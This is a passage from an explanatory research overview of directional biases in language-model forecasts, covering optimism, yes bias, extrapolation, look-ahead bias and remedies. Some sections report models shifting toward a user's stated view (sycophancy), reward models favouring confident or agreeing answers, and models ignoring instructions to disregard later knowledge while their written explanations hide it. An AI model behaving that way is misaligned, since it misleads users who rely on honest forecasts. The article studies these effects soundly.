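- The gap was about 30% smaller for prices, and 55% smaller for earnings, when a company's shares also traded in the United States, where companies get more coverage in English.
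- When the researchers added summaries of two years of Chinese news to the prompt, the gap disappeared. GPT-4.1's forecasts became less optimistic, while DeepSeek's did not change.
- The models agreed about American companies, and about invented companies with Chinese-sounding names.

The last result is evidence against a general bias in favor of Chinese companies. GPT-4.1's error was in a consistent direction across these companies, but that direction depended on which news was missing. Cao and colleagues point out that nobody could have predicted the direction, because developers rarely disclose what their training text contains. Missing news could make a model too pessimistic about companies in another country or period.

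Because this optimism varies between companies, it also distorts their ranking. GPT-4.1 was most optimistic about the companies whose bad news it had missed, which are the ones an investor most needs to avoid.

Human analysts may have picked up the same bias. Around the time of ChatGPT's release, analysts in the United States became slightly more optimistic about Chinese companies relative to analysts in China, mainly about companies with the largest gaps in news coverage. Cao and colleagues say they can't show that ChatGPT caused this change.

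### Forecasts of share returns

The clearest evidence of optimism comes from a test without company names or news. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) picked 50 months at random between 1926 and 2023, and ten shares in each. They gave GPT-4o up to ten years of monthly returns for each share and asked for the next month's return. The 485 usable forecasts averaged 2.0%, compared with 1.38% for the past returns in the prompts and 1.12% for the actual next-month returns.

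GPT-4o's forecasts of monthly returns averaged 0.62 percentage points above the shares' past average and 0.88 points above their actual returns. The second gap is large over a year, because the forecast 2.0% a month compounds to about 27% and the actual 1.12% to about 14%. Fewer than 1% of the forecasts were negative, which raised the average. But the middle and upper forecasts were also higher than the shares' past averages, so the small number of negative forecasts can't fully explain why the forecasts were too high.

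The comparison with the past is statistically firmer than the one with outcomes. The 0.88-point gap between forecasts and outcomes has a p-value of 0.11, so it could be luck. Shares tend to rise and fall together, so the 485 forecasts cover only 50 separate market movements. If the market's monthly return typically varies by about 4.5 points, the standard error over 50 months would be about 0.6 points, before counting the luck of individual companies. Chen and colleagues had found a highly significant gap in earlier runs with 10,000 prompts, which makes luck a less likely explanation, provided those prompts covered many more months.

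The researchers also asked for the average monthly return over the next ten years. GPT-4o's answers averaged 4.11%. At that rate, an investment would grow to more than 120 times its value in that time, which the model apparently did not calculate before answering.

Yet GPT-4o underestimated the chance of very large gains. Chen and colleagues asked it for a low value that the return had a 10% chance of falling below, and a high value that it had a 10% chance of exceeding. 11% of returns were below the low value, but 19% were above the high one. Very large gains matter because a few of them do much to raise the average return. GPT-4o might well have given too low a probability that a share would gain more than 20% in a month, even though its average forecast was too high.

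On this measure the model did better than executives. Its ranges were meant to contain 80% of the returns and contained 69%. In an earlier study by Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, chief financial officers' 80% ranges for the return on the whole stock market contained only 36% of the outcomes.

The direction of GPT-4o's lean also depended on how the researchers displayed the data. Its forecasts were above the past average when they showed it bar charts of each share's monthly returns, but below the average when they showed it line charts of the same shares' prices over the same months. The difference was 1.76 points a month, nearly three times the 0.62-point lean in the main test. Because prices and returns contain the same information about the past, an investor could not measure GPT-4o's optimism about shares once and then subtract it from every forecast. Earlier research found that people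 react the other way round, expecting less after seeing returns than after seeing prices.

### Trends that don't last

Forecasts can also be too high because the forecaster expects a recent rise to continue, which economists call extrapolation. Extrapolation also makes forecasts too low after a fall, so it looks like optimism in some periods and pessimism in others.

Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rank the shares from 1,283 past contests, in which people had ranked ten shares by how well they expected them to do the following week. It was given only the returns of the previous 12 weeks. It tended to rank recent winners highest, and gave the latest week more than ten times the weight of the week before. The human contestants did the same, but less strongly. Shares that had risen tended to fall back a little, so the extrapolation was in the wrong direction. These rankings can't show optimism,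 though, because they only compare shares with each other.

Real markets don't reveal how much extrapolation would have been correct, so Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, used artificial series that followed a known rule:

next value = ρ × current value + random shock

Here ρ (rho) is the persistence of the series. If the current value is 50 and ρ is 0.2, the best forecast for the next value is 10. A model that behaves as if ρ were 0.6 will forecast 30, which is 20 too high. After a value of −50 it will forecast −30 instead of −10, which is 20 too low. Over a long series these errors cancel, so the mean signed error is zero.

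The researchers showed each model a chart of 40 past values and calculated the persistence its forecasts implied. In forecasts of the next value, the implied persistence was close to the true figure for GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro. It was too high for the smaller GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, as it is for people, and the error was largest when the true persistence was low. In forecasts five steps ahead, it was too high for the larger models too. Telling the larger models what kind of rule the series followed made their forecasts of the next value worse.

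These results match Chen and colleagues' findings for GPT-4o, but the two studies are harder to reconcile on larger models. When Chen and colleagues gave models a year of past S&P 500 returns and asked about the next six months, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro extrapolated about as much as GPT-4o. In another test, with artificial returns, GPT-4o extrapolated almost as strongly when falls tended to follow rises as when more rises did. The models in both studies are now old, and newer ones may do better.

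The contrarian preference that Lee and colleagues found seems to contradict these findings, but their models were given arguments in words, while GPT-4o was extending columns of numbers. GPT-4o's forecasts didn't use the pattern that short-term returns reverse, even though Chen and colleagues note that it could easily summarise the evidence for it.

GPT-4o was much more optimistic about the S&P 500 than individual American investors were. On a scale from −1 (the market will fall) to +1 (it will rise), its answers averaged +0.37 over 438 months. In a monthly measure from a survey of the investors, the share expecting a rise exceeded the share expecting a fall by only 6.5 percentage points, or +0.065 on the same scale. GPT-4o was not necessarily too optimistic, because the outcomes would average +0.40 if the market rose in 70 out of 100 six-month periods and fell in the other 30.

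### Imitating executives

*CFOs Meet LLMs* compares a newer model, GPT-5.4, with company executives. The model played the chief financial officer of a particular company on a particular date and rated its optimism about the American economy from 0 to 100. The researchers matched each rating with the real executive's answer to the same survey question. Across surveys from 2002 to 2025, the model averaged 56.6 and the executives 60.1.

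The imitations were slightly more pessimistic than the originals, but a rating of 57 out of 100 cannot be checked against later events. The paper also acknowledges that the executives' own expectations may be biased.

If an executive had answered the survey before, the prompt usually included up to 12 of their earlier answers and told the model to treat them as a strong guide to that person's "optimism bias". Without this guidance, the average gap might have been larger, smaller or reversed.

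The researchers use the first quarter of 2020 as an informal test for look-ahead bias. They told GPT-5.4 to use no information from after February 14, 2020, a few weeks before the pandemic shut down much of the economy. Its optimism did not fall compared with the preceding quarters, and neither did the executives'. A model that drew on what happened next would almost certainly have been less optimistic. But this is only one quarter, and the executives' earlier answers would have helped keep the ratings steady anyway.

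That quarter also shows how a sound forecaster can look optimistic. Forecasts of ordinary growth made in February 2020 turned out to be far too high. A thousand such forecasts, each about a different company, would all have been wrong in the same direction because of one event. A rising market makes sensible forecasts look pessimistic.

### When the model has read the ending

Researchers could average out such shocks by testing a model on decades of history, but its training data includes the outcomes of those decades. That exposure can do more than shrink a signed error. Suppose that growth is 2.5% in 18 out of 20 years and −3% in the other two. A forecaster who can't see the recessions coming should forecast the average, 1.95%, every year. The errors are −0.55 points in each of the 18 normal years and +4.95 points in each of the two recessions, so they average to zero.

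Suppose a model makes the same forecasts but has memorized the two recessions. It gets those years right and is still 0.55 points too low in the others, so its mean signed error is about −0.5 and it looks pessimistic. A model that was half a point too optimistic in normal years would look almost unbiased. Memorized dramatic events are therefore especially misleading, and models probably memorize those events best.

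Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, found a simple way to detect such memory. They gave a model the latest American interest rate, inflation and growth figures and asked for a forecast one year ahead. One prompt gave the figures' real date, such as November 15, 2008, and another dated the same figures February 15, 2030. In both prompts, they told the model to use no other knowledge from after November 2005. A model that followed this instruction would make the same forecasts under both dates.

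The test covered 80 dates between 2005 and 2025, with 100 forecasts for each version of each prompt. All three models (Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1) failed. The differences were greatest around the financial crisis and the pandemic.

In November 2008, the latest figures were 0.8% for growth and 3.7% for inflation. Given the real date, all three models treated these figures as the start of a recession and forecast lower growth, inflation and interest rates than they did when given a fake date in 2030. With the fake date, they gave more weight to the risk of inflation. The figures for May 2021 were similar, at 0.4% for growth and 4.2% for inflation. This time the real date raised the growth forecasts, because the models associated it with the recovery from the pandemic. In a test against real outcomes, the models' knowledge of these periods would have hidden any optimism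 in 2008 and any pessimism in 2021.

The models' written explanations often didn't reveal the problem. DeepSeek was given the same low interest rate in the 2008 and 2030 versions of the prompt. Its 2008 answer seemed to be based on the figures, since it gave the already low rate as the reason a recession was the main danger, but its 2030 answer put more weight on inflation.

A model might also react to the date itself, without any memory of events. Eliseev and Seleznev tested this by trying different fake dates up to 2035. The forecasts usually differed much less between fake dates than between the real date and a fake one. Qwen3's growth forecasts from the February 2025 figures were among the exceptions, so sensitivity to dates explains some, but not most, of the differences.

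In a second version of the test, the models could use anything they knew up to the real date, as in an ordinary historical test. They failed again, but part of the difference is legitimate, since a forecaster in May 2021 would have known about the pandemic. That knowledge still makes the historical test too easy, because a model may know much less about the background when it forecasts a new date. Some answers also clearly used later information. Qwen3's inflation forecast for August 2008, for example, referred to the collapse in oil prices later that year.

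These tests compare forecasts with each other, so they don't show whether models are too optimistic about growth or inflation. But they cast doubt on historical studies that rely on telling a model to ignore what came later. *CFOs Meet LLMs* relies on such an instruction for a different model, and one quarter without a dip is weak evidence that the instruction worked throughout.

*A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* tries to measure memory directly. The researchers give the model a company and a date, without any news, and ask whether the share closed up or down the next day. They then check whether the model's headline scores predict returns better when it seems to remember more. Their main data are 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023, and they compare these with 7,568 headlines from 2024, outside the training period.

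The surest way to prevent a model from remembering outcomes is to have it forecast dates after its training text ends. Cao and colleagues did this for all their price and earnings forecasts. Chen and colleagues did it only when testing extrapolation, which was about as strong from March to November 2024 as before the cutoff. Their evidence of optimism comes from returns up to 2023. However, the prompts contained no names or dates, so GPT-4o would have had trouble recognising the shares. Even if it had recognised them, memory would normally have brought its forecasts closer to the truth.

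The drawback is that the period after a model's cutoff is short, so one market movement can dominate it. Cao and colleagues' forecasts were all for the same day in December. Chinese shares had jumped in late September 2024, after the government announced measures to support the economy, and many sensible forecasts from June would have been too low. The comparison between GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek is still valid because both faced the same prices. The rally also makes it more striking that the higher forecasts were less accurate. But if a model's forecasts had matched the December prices on average, that would be weak evidence that the model was unbiased.

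If market returns vary by 4.5 points a month, their average over nine months has a standard error of 1.5 points. If a model were too optimistic by 0.88 points a month, the gap that Chen and colleagues measured, it would take about 105 months for that bias to reach two standard errors. Nobody would still be using the model after nearly nine years. Researchers could get an answer sooner by asking the model how far each share will beat the market, which removes the movement that shares have in common. But this test would not detect excess optimism about the market as a whole.

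## Where do these leans come from?

A lean could come from a model's training text, its post-training, its reaction to good and bad news, or the questions and articles people give it. These explanations predict different errors. For example, cheerful training text might make a model optimistic, while rewards for agreeing might make it affirm bad outcomes as readily as good ones.

### Cheerful words and eventful news

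People use positive words more than negative ones. *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias* (Dodds, Clark and Desu, 2014) collected ratings of 100,000 words from 24 bodies of text in 10 languages and found that they generally leaned positive, almost regardless of how common the words were. A model that learns to predict such text will probably learn to write cheerfully, which may help explain its happy endings. But the study measured words, not claims about the future. Wedding speeches, for example, are full of happy words but contain almost no information about how many marriages last. The positivity of language would make forecasts optimistic only if models judged how often good things happen by how warmly people write about them.

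News could have a different effect, because newspapers report mergers that happen and seldom mention the thousands of companies that didn't merge that day. A model that judged frequency by coverage would overestimate how often things happen, which is yes bias. It might also be pessimistic, since disasters get more coverage than quiet years. This is a reasonable guess, but it needs to be tested with an experiment.

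Cho and Koshiyama looked for an effect of language on skew. Skew varied 4.7 times as much between models as between languages, and average skew across models was between +6.5 and +8.1 in all six languages. They conclude that models don't inherit the differences in positivity between human languages.

That is evidence against a lean that depends on the prompt's language. It is a poor test of whether positive text has any effect, because Dodds and colleagues found positivity in every language they studied, and an effect common to all languages would raise every score without creating differences between them. Models also learn from many languages at once, so a model answering in Korean may be using what it learned from English. And Skew measures acquiescence, and there is no obvious reason cheerful words would cause it.

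Models that haven't yet gone through post-training provide better evidence, since they have learned from text and little else. Cho and Koshiyama tested 11 of them and found six positive scores and five negative ones, ranging from −33.7 to +16.1. If training on ordinary text made models affirm whatever a question names, nearly all of these scores should have been positive.

### Before and after post-training

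Each of those 11 models also has a chat version with the same design and original training, plus post-training. Cho and Koshiyama gave both versions the 60 scenarios, ten times each. The last column below is the share of the earlier version's answers that the researchers could use.

| Model | Skew before | Skew after | Change | Usable answers before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | −5.6 | at least 91% |
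| Qwen3 1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | −9.1 | at least 91% |
| Qwen3 4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | −15.9 | at least 91% |
| Qwen3 8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | −14.0 | at least 91% |
| Qwen3 14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | −16.2 | at least 91% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | +40.9 | at least 91% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | +25.1 | at least 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | +20.0 | 58–63% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | +15.2 | 58–63% |
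| Gemma 2 2B | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 | at least 91% |
| Mistral Small 24B | +8.0 | +5.2 | −2.8 | 10.6% |

After post-training, Skew fell for all five Qwen models and rose for all four Llama models. Skew counts acquiescence twice, so the change per question is half the change in Skew. The Llama models' answers rose by about 8 to 20 percentage points per question, whether the question named a good outcome or a bad one, and the Qwen models' answers fell by about 3 to 8 points. So post-training can greatly change how readily a model affirms things, but these results don't show whether it makes models more optimistic.

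They also contradict the simple theory that making a model helpful teaches it to say yes, which would predict a rise in every family. Post-training didn't reliably reduce the error either. Cho and Koshiyama write that it "compresses bias" in all five Qwen pairs, but two of the five ended further from zero than they began. Across the table, five models moved closer to zero and six moved away.

The nine consistent shifts are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Cho and Koshiyama put the probability of five falls by chance at 1 in 32, and of four rises at 1 in 16. Both probabilities double if nobody predicted the directions beforehand. Models from one developer share much of their post-training, so the Qwen and Llama results are closer to two observations than to nine.

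The missing answers matter less for Llama than for Mistral. Cho and Koshiyama say that the unusable Llama answers had the wrong format, and that these errors were unrelated to whether the question named a good or a bad outcome. For Mistral, 10.6% of 1,200 answers is about one per question, which is too few to conclude much from a change of 2.8 points.

A more serious problem is that a model without post-training may not be answering the question. The smallest Llama's score of −33.7 is what a model would get if it wrote "33" for every question and its opposite. In that case, post-training may have changed the number it defaults to, or taught it to take account of the word "not". Giving the earlier versions the control questions, which state the correct probability, would help to settle this, because a model that still answers 33% when the text says 10% isn't basing its answer on the question.

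Cho and Koshiyama hypothesize that Qwen's post-training put more weight on truthfulness and Llama's on helpfulness, and that Gemma learned from a larger conversational model.

### What reward models prefer

Post-training often relies on a reward model, which learns from people's choices between replies and then scores new ones. Developers train the assistant to write replies that score highly, so it may learn the reward model's biases along with people's preference for agreeable answers.

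One such bias is toward confidence. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, took replies from a standard test set and added a confidence rating to each, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). When two copies of a reply differed only in this rating, the reward models consistently preferred the confident copy, even if the reply was bad. The researchers then compared two models before and after training on human preferences. On common-sense questions, the models' confidence ratings were widely spread before this training and mostly near the top of the scale afterward.

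The effect on calibration was less clear. Leng and colleagues say that ordinary training with a reward model made calibration worse, but when their Llama 3 8B model answered directly, its calibration error fell on four of the six question sets. Its accuracy rose on all four, so some of the extra confidence was justified.

Newer reward models still favor confident answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including the one that led a major ranking. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some answers. All five models scored blunt wrong answers above hedged wrong ones, though a sensible reward model would do the reverse. When the correct answer was the hedged one, their accuracy at picking it over a wrong answer dropped by 22.6% on average. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, a 2025 review, describes earlier work in which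 reward models scored plain statements above statements with words that stress certainty, which suggests that bluntness is what raises the score.

Overconfidence makes low forecasts lower as well as high ones higher, so it is not in itself a lean toward "yes". Rewards for confidence could produce acquiescence only if models learned the cruder rule that high numbers earn high scores. Researchers could check this by showing a reward model forecasts of 30% and 70% for the same event, then the same two forecasts for the opposite event. If the reward model gave the 70% forecast the higher score both times, it would train models toward acquiescence.

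Fein and colleagues also tested whether reward models agree with the user, using questions that each model got right when the user offered no opinion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favored that answer between 24% and 63% of the time. This is a more direct route to sycophancy, but the researchers didn't examine whether assistants pick up these biases during training.

Another of their results may help explain why Qwen and Llama moved in opposite directions. An older reward model favoured long answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that preference, penalised length so heavily that they sometimes scored short wrong answers above long correct ones. Developers who try to train out agreement could overshoot in the same way, and some may try harder than others.

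Reward models offer only weak evidence of optimism in the strict sense. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) reports that reward models scored positive words higher than negative ones, and that eight of ten distinguished more sharply among the positive words. But the words were scored as answers to a request for the "greatest thing ever", so a positive word was the right kind of answer. Running the same test with "worst thing ever" would be more informative.

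### Good surprises and bad ones

Optimism could also develop as a model reacts to events, if good news changes its expectations more than bad news does. *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues, 2024) tested this with an imaginary gambling trip. Claude 1.3 visited four casinos 24 times each and chose between two slot machines on every visit. Each machine had a fixed chance, either 25% or 75%, of paying 50 cents, and otherwise paid nothing. The prompt listed all earlier results.

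The researchers fitted a standard model of learning to the choices:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (payout − old estimate)

The learning rate, α, is 0 for someone who ignores new results and 1 for someone who believes only the latest one. Over 50 runs, the rate averaged 0.87 for better-than-expected payouts and 0.10 for worse-than-expected ones. Suppose Claude expected 25 cents from a machine. A payout of 50 cents would raise the estimate to about 47 cents, while a payout of nothing would lower it only to 22.5 cents. With these rates, the long-run estimate for a machine that pays 25% of the time would match a correct learner's estimate for one that pays 74% of the time.

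If Claude made forecasts like that, it would be very optimistic. But the researchers inferred these estimates from its choices and never asked it for a probability. They acknowledge that some other process might explain the pattern. One possibility is a habit of repeating earlier choices.

Two variations suggest that the asymmetry has more to do with the model's own choices than with good news in general. When the prompt also revealed what the other machine would have paid, Claude learned more from bad results than from good ones for the machine it had not chosen. When "someone else" had played, Claude learned equally from good and bad results. A model forecasting how a stranger's firm will do hasn't chosen anything, so its situation is closer to the second variation, where the bias disappeared. The finding may matter more for models that work as agents and see the results of their own decisions.

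The asymmetry can arise without human text or human raters. Schubert and colleagues trained small models from scratch only to win these games, and those models showed the same asymmetries and played better than Claude or people. Ignoring an occasional loss may be a good strategy in this game because it keeps a player from abandoning a good machine.

*CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) ran a similar game on 35 models, ten times each. It defined optimism bias as the learning rate for good surprises minus the rate for bad ones. All of the seven best-known models except Google's text-bison showed a very strong bias. The result is therefore not unique to Claude, but all these models are now old.

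*Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (Zeng and Zhang, 2026) found the opposite asymmetry. Zeng and Zhang had Qwen3 8B estimate the chance that intensive-care patients would need a ventilator within 24 hours. In about 4,500 cases, they then altered the latest breathing measurements to look better or worse by matching amounts.

| Strength of the new evidence | Change when worse | Change when better | Asymmetry after adjustment |
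|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle | +16.4 points | −11.7 points | −0.030 |
| Moderate | +30.9 points | −18.7 points | +0.061 |
| Strong | +45.2 points | −25.6 points | +0.158 |

A 30% risk can rise by 70 points but fall by only 30, so the last column divides each change by the largest change possible in that direction. A positive figure means the model reacted more strongly to bad news. Even after this adjustment, the model overweighted bad news when the evidence was moderate or strong, but not when it was subtle.

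This looks like pessimism, but it could also come from a model reacting more strongly to evidence for the outcome named in the question, because worse measurements also made "yes" more likely. Asking for the chance that the patient would *avoid* a ventilator would separate the two explanations. A bad reading may also be stronger evidence about a patient than an equally large improvement, in which case some asymmetry is correct.

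Zeng and Zhang found that the model's own earlier answers may be another source of error. When the prompt included the model's previous assessment of the patient, its risk estimates were 9.5 points higher on average than when the prompt included only the current data, and its average error was 3.6 points larger. In a separate test, changing the supplied earlier estimate from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by 26 points, with the medical data unchanged. A lean in an early forecast could therefore persist through a long conversation.

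### Questions, articles and reasons

Forecasting questions are usually about events that somebody has suggested might happen, such as a minister resigning by June, and most of these events don't happen. A model may treat the question itself as stronger evidence for the event than it is. The bots whose probabilities for narrow price ranges added up to too much may have made this mistake, although hedging is another explanation. One could test this with questions that a program generates from tables of statistics, since nobody chose those outcomes as newsworthy. If the yes bias were just as large on those questions, with the same share of "yes" outcomes, the selection of questions wouldn't be the cause.

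News searches could add to the problem. Suppose that 20 of 100 rumoured takeovers go ahead, and that an article calling the deal likely appears for 18 of those 20 and for 40 of the other 80. Of the 58 deals with an article, 31% go ahead, compared with only 5% of the 42 without one. A model that forecasts 60% whenever it finds an article, and otherwise uses the base rate of 20%, will average 43%, which is 23 points too high. It gives the articles too much weight. It also fails to lower its forecast when it finds no article, even though a missing article is evidence against a deal, because nobody publishes an article to announce that no deal is under discussion.

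Experiments show that news can mislead models, but they mostly measure accuracy rather than leans. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that recent news improved some forecasts and worsened others, partly because models relied too much on rumours and the latest events. Rumours are usually about something happening, so relying on them should push forecasts toward "yes". *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on a forecasting system, found that advanced search was critical on a wide range of prediction-market questions, although earlier work had found that search made models less accurate. Search may reduce a lean when it finds useful evidence and create one when it finds mainly speculation. In tests on past events, search can also turn up the outcome, which would hide a lean.

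Tests for such an effect must separate it from ordinary variation between runs. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), which studies how added articles can mislead forecasting systems, ran one system twice with no added articles. The forecasts differed by 6 points on average, and 12% of the answers flipped. Because any relevant article might move a forecast, the study also measured and subtracted the effect of adding five balanced articles. This control is relevant to yes bias because, if balanced articles about an event raised its probability on average, merely reading about the event would be enough to make a model consider it more likely.

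Writing out reasons might have a similar effect, if describing how an event could happen leads a model to judge it more likely. The limited evidence suggests the opposite. In Huang's moral dilemmas, the model most inclined to affirm became less so when it reasoned at length. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning improved five models' accuracy on a probability puzzle by 9% on average. But neither test involved real events, and a puzzle with a fixed answer gives a model little opportunity to construct a plausible story.

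### How far the experiments go

Post-training has the best experimental support as a cause, but only for acquiescence, and mostly in small models. The biases of reward models are also well established, but it is still a guess that they make forecasts too high. Asymmetric updating has been shown in slot-machine games, but it probably depends on who made the choice, and the hospital experiment showed a bias in the opposite direction. Search, cheerful language, news coverage and the choice of questions are plausible causes of a directional error, but they are largely untested.

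A single experiment could test several of these explanations. Leng and colleagues used publicly available versions of the same model from before and after training on human preferences. Researchers could ask such versions, and the original model trained only on text, to forecast a list of good and bad events and their opposites, with and without news articles, and then compare the forecasts with the outcomes. A lean already present in the text-only model would have to come from the text or the questions, and one that appeared only when the model read articles would come from the search.

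## Can a lean be corrected?

People can correct a model's lean without knowing its cause, provided that the lean stays the same from one set of questions to the next, just as someone whose bathroom scale reads two kilos too high can subtract two kilos. But removing a lean may not reduce hedging or noise. The easiest remedies change the question, others combine or adjust the answers, and the hardest is to retrain the model.

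### Instructions in the prompt

Phil Godzin's bot was the best of late 2024. According to Metaculus, he told the models in his prompt that they had been overconfident in the past and that 35% of Metaculus questions resolve "yes". The bot showed no clear lean, but this base rate was only one of several precautions and may have contributed little. Giving a model a base rate can remove a lean only if the rate is roughly right. In the second quarter of 2025, only 20% of the tournament's yes/no questions resolved "yes", so a model that started from 35% would have started 15 points too high.

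Other evidence for base-rate prompts is weak. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) compared dozens of prompts with a plain one. Telling models to begin with the base rate improved the Brier score by 0.011, but the gain was not statistically significant after adjusting for the number of prompts. In Metaculus's surveys of bot makers, rigorous base-rate calculation correlated with higher scores among the winners of the fall 2025 tournament (0.38), but not in spring 2026 (0.02).

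Metaculus tells its own bots to put extra weight on the status quo, instead of giving them a base rate. Before answering, the model writes down what will happen if nothing changes, then describes one scenario that leads to "no" and one that leads to "yes". The advice should reduce a tendency to expect too many events, but not acquiescence. It lowers the forecast for "Will the minister resign by June?" and raises the forecast for "Will the minister still be in office in June?", so if the two added up to 120% before, they may well still add up to 120% afterward. All these bots use the same prompt, so comparing them can't show how much the advice helps.

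Cho and Koshiyama told GPT-5.4 that AI systems often overestimate good outcomes and underestimate bad ones, and asked it to correct for this. Its mean estimate fell from 49.5% to 46.0%, which they report as a drop of 3.6 points, or about a third of the model's Skew of +10. But Skew adds together the answers about good and bad outcomes, so if the mean covers both equally, a 3.6-point drop in the mean lowers Skew by 7.2, or nearly three quarters. A mean of 49.5% would also imply a starting Skew of −1, not +10. The mean probably comes from a different mix of answers, so comparing its drop with the Skew of +10 isn't very informative.

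A lower mean isn't evidence of better forecasts. A model that followed the warning exactly would lower its estimates for good outcomes and raise them for bad ones, so if there were equal numbers of each, the mean might not change. If both sets of estimates fell, the model became less acquiescent, not less optimistic. On a list of real events, subtracting 3.6 points from every forecast improves the Brier score only if the forecasts were more than 1.8 points too high on average. Forecasts that were one point too high on average would end up 2.6 points too low. Cho and Koshiyama's scenarios have no outcomes, so nobody can tell whether the warning made the forecasts more accurate.

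Instructions don't seem to reduce hedging much. *AIA Forecaster* found simple changes to the prompt largely ineffective and adjusted the forecasts afterward instead.

### Hiding the user's view

A founder who wants an honest forecast can describe her firm as a stranger's and leave out her own estimate of 70%. She should keep the facts behind the estimate, such as a signed contract, because they are evidence. If she also wants a pitch that assumes the firm will survive, she should ask for the forecast first, in a separate conversation. Botas and colleagues found much larger shifts toward the user's view when the task itself assumed a claim was true.

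Attributing the 70% to somebody else helps less, because some of the models that Atwell and colleagues tested moved nearly as far toward a third person's opinion as toward the user's. Shapira and colleagues found that telling models not to be sycophantic also made them reject valid corrections.

Hiding the user's view removes only the part of the error that depends on the user. If a model's forecasts are ten points too high for everyone, they will be ten points too high for the anonymous founder as well.

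### Asking both ways

Acquiescence has a simple remedy. Ask in one conversation whether the event will happen and in another whether it will fail to happen, then combine the answers, in percent:

corrected forecast = [P(event) + 100 − P(no event)] / 2

In the symbols used for Skew, the two answers for a good event are t + v + a and 100 − t − v + a, so the formula gives t + v, the true chance plus the optimism. This removes acquiescence (a) but not optimism or any tendency to expect too many events. It doesn't remove hedging either, because a model that answers 55% and 45% still ends up at 55%. It reduces noise about as much as a second run of the original question would.

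The table applies the formula to the hypothetical firms that have a 60% chance of failing.

| Forecaster | "Will it fail?" | "Will it survive?" | Corrected chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiescent | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| Optimistic | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Both | 60% | 60% | 50% |

In the last row, the correction makes the forecast of failure worse. The original answer was right because the two errors cancelled, and the formula removes only one of them. The correction still lowers the average squared error from a² + v² to v² across an equal mix of good and bad outcomes. But someone who asks a model only about disasters could lose accuracy by asking both ways.

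*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) tested a related method on GPT-4o mini, using questions based on news articles. The method adjusts a forecast to agree better with the model's forecast for the opposite question. One round cut the average inconsistency between such pairs from 0.036 to 0.012, and four rounds cut it to 0.004. The share of pairs with a marked inconsistency fell from 43% to 9%. Rewording the question without reversing it left an inconsistency of 0.024 after four rounds, so extra answers alone don't explain the improvement. These figures measure agreement between forecasts, not accuracy, and a model that answered 50% to every question would show no inconsistency.

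When a list of options covers every possible outcome, dividing each probability by the total also removes the average error, whether it came from acquiescence or hedging. But an optimistic model will still give too much probability to desirable outcomes.

### Averaging runs and models

Averaging repeated runs reduces noise but doesn't remove a lean that the runs share. In *AIA Forecaster*, averaging ten runs improved the Brier score from 0.1182 for a single run to 0.1140. On a second set of questions, most of the gain came from the first five runs.

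Averaging models that lean in opposite directions can also reduce a lean. By Cho and Koshiyama's scores, GPT-5.4 overestimates whatever outcome a question names by about 5 points and Claude Sonnet 4.6 underestimates it by about 4, so an equal mix of the two would be nearly free of acquiescence. But 14 of the 16 models they scored lean the same way, so an equal mix of all 16 would still be nearly 4 points too high, and adding more models with similar leans wouldn't change that.

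Adding more models doesn't always improve forecasts either. In spring 2026, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the Pros and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, but Metaculus found that much larger teams did clearly worse.

Averaging can also introduce hedging. Suppose one run finds a decisive document and forecasts 90%, while four others miss it and forecast 50%. The average is 58%, although anyone who had read the document would say 90%. The AIA system therefore has a supervising model look for disagreements between runs and search for evidence to settle them, which adds information that plain averaging can't provide. This approach gave a Brier score of 0.1125, compared with 0.1168 when a model only read the separate forecasts and chose a number.

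### Adjusting the numbers

Recalibration can remove both a lean and hedging, if past outcomes can be used to measure them. After its tournament in the third quarter of 2024, Metaculus suggested lowering a bot's forecast of 30% to 20%. Events that the bots put at 29% had happened only 12% of the time, so the suggested correction goes a little over halfway to the observed frequency. A partial correction is sensible because the observed frequency is based on perhaps two dozen questions.

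One point on the curve can't determine both an intercept (which shifts every forecast) and a slope (which stretches forecasts away from 50%). Suppose, for illustration, that forecasts of 70% were correct and should stay where they are. The log-odds of 20%, 30% and 70% are −1.39, −0.85 and +0.85, so the correction has to satisfy

−1.39 = c − 0.85k

0.85 = c + 0.85k

Adding the two equations gives c = −0.27, and subtracting them gives k = 1.32. The table compares this correction with a pure shift and a pure stretch that also turn 30% into 20%.

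| Original forecast | Shift only (c = −0.54) | Stretch only (k = 1.64) | Both (c = −0.27, k = 1.32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 3% | 4% |
| 30% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 37% | 50% | 43% |
| 70% | 58% | 80% | 70% |
| 90% | 84% | 97% | 93% |

The AIA system uses only a stretch, multiplying the log-odds by √3. This turns 30% into 19%, almost exactly what Metaculus suggested, but also turns 70% into 81%. The report's appendix gives a more general formula that includes a shift, but the system sets the shift to zero, so a forecast of 50% stays at 50% even if such events happen only 40% of the time. The team chose the stretch because it had seen models hedge. In one example, OpenAI's o3 lowered its forecast that a swimming record would survive another month from 98% to 97% to allow for unknowns.

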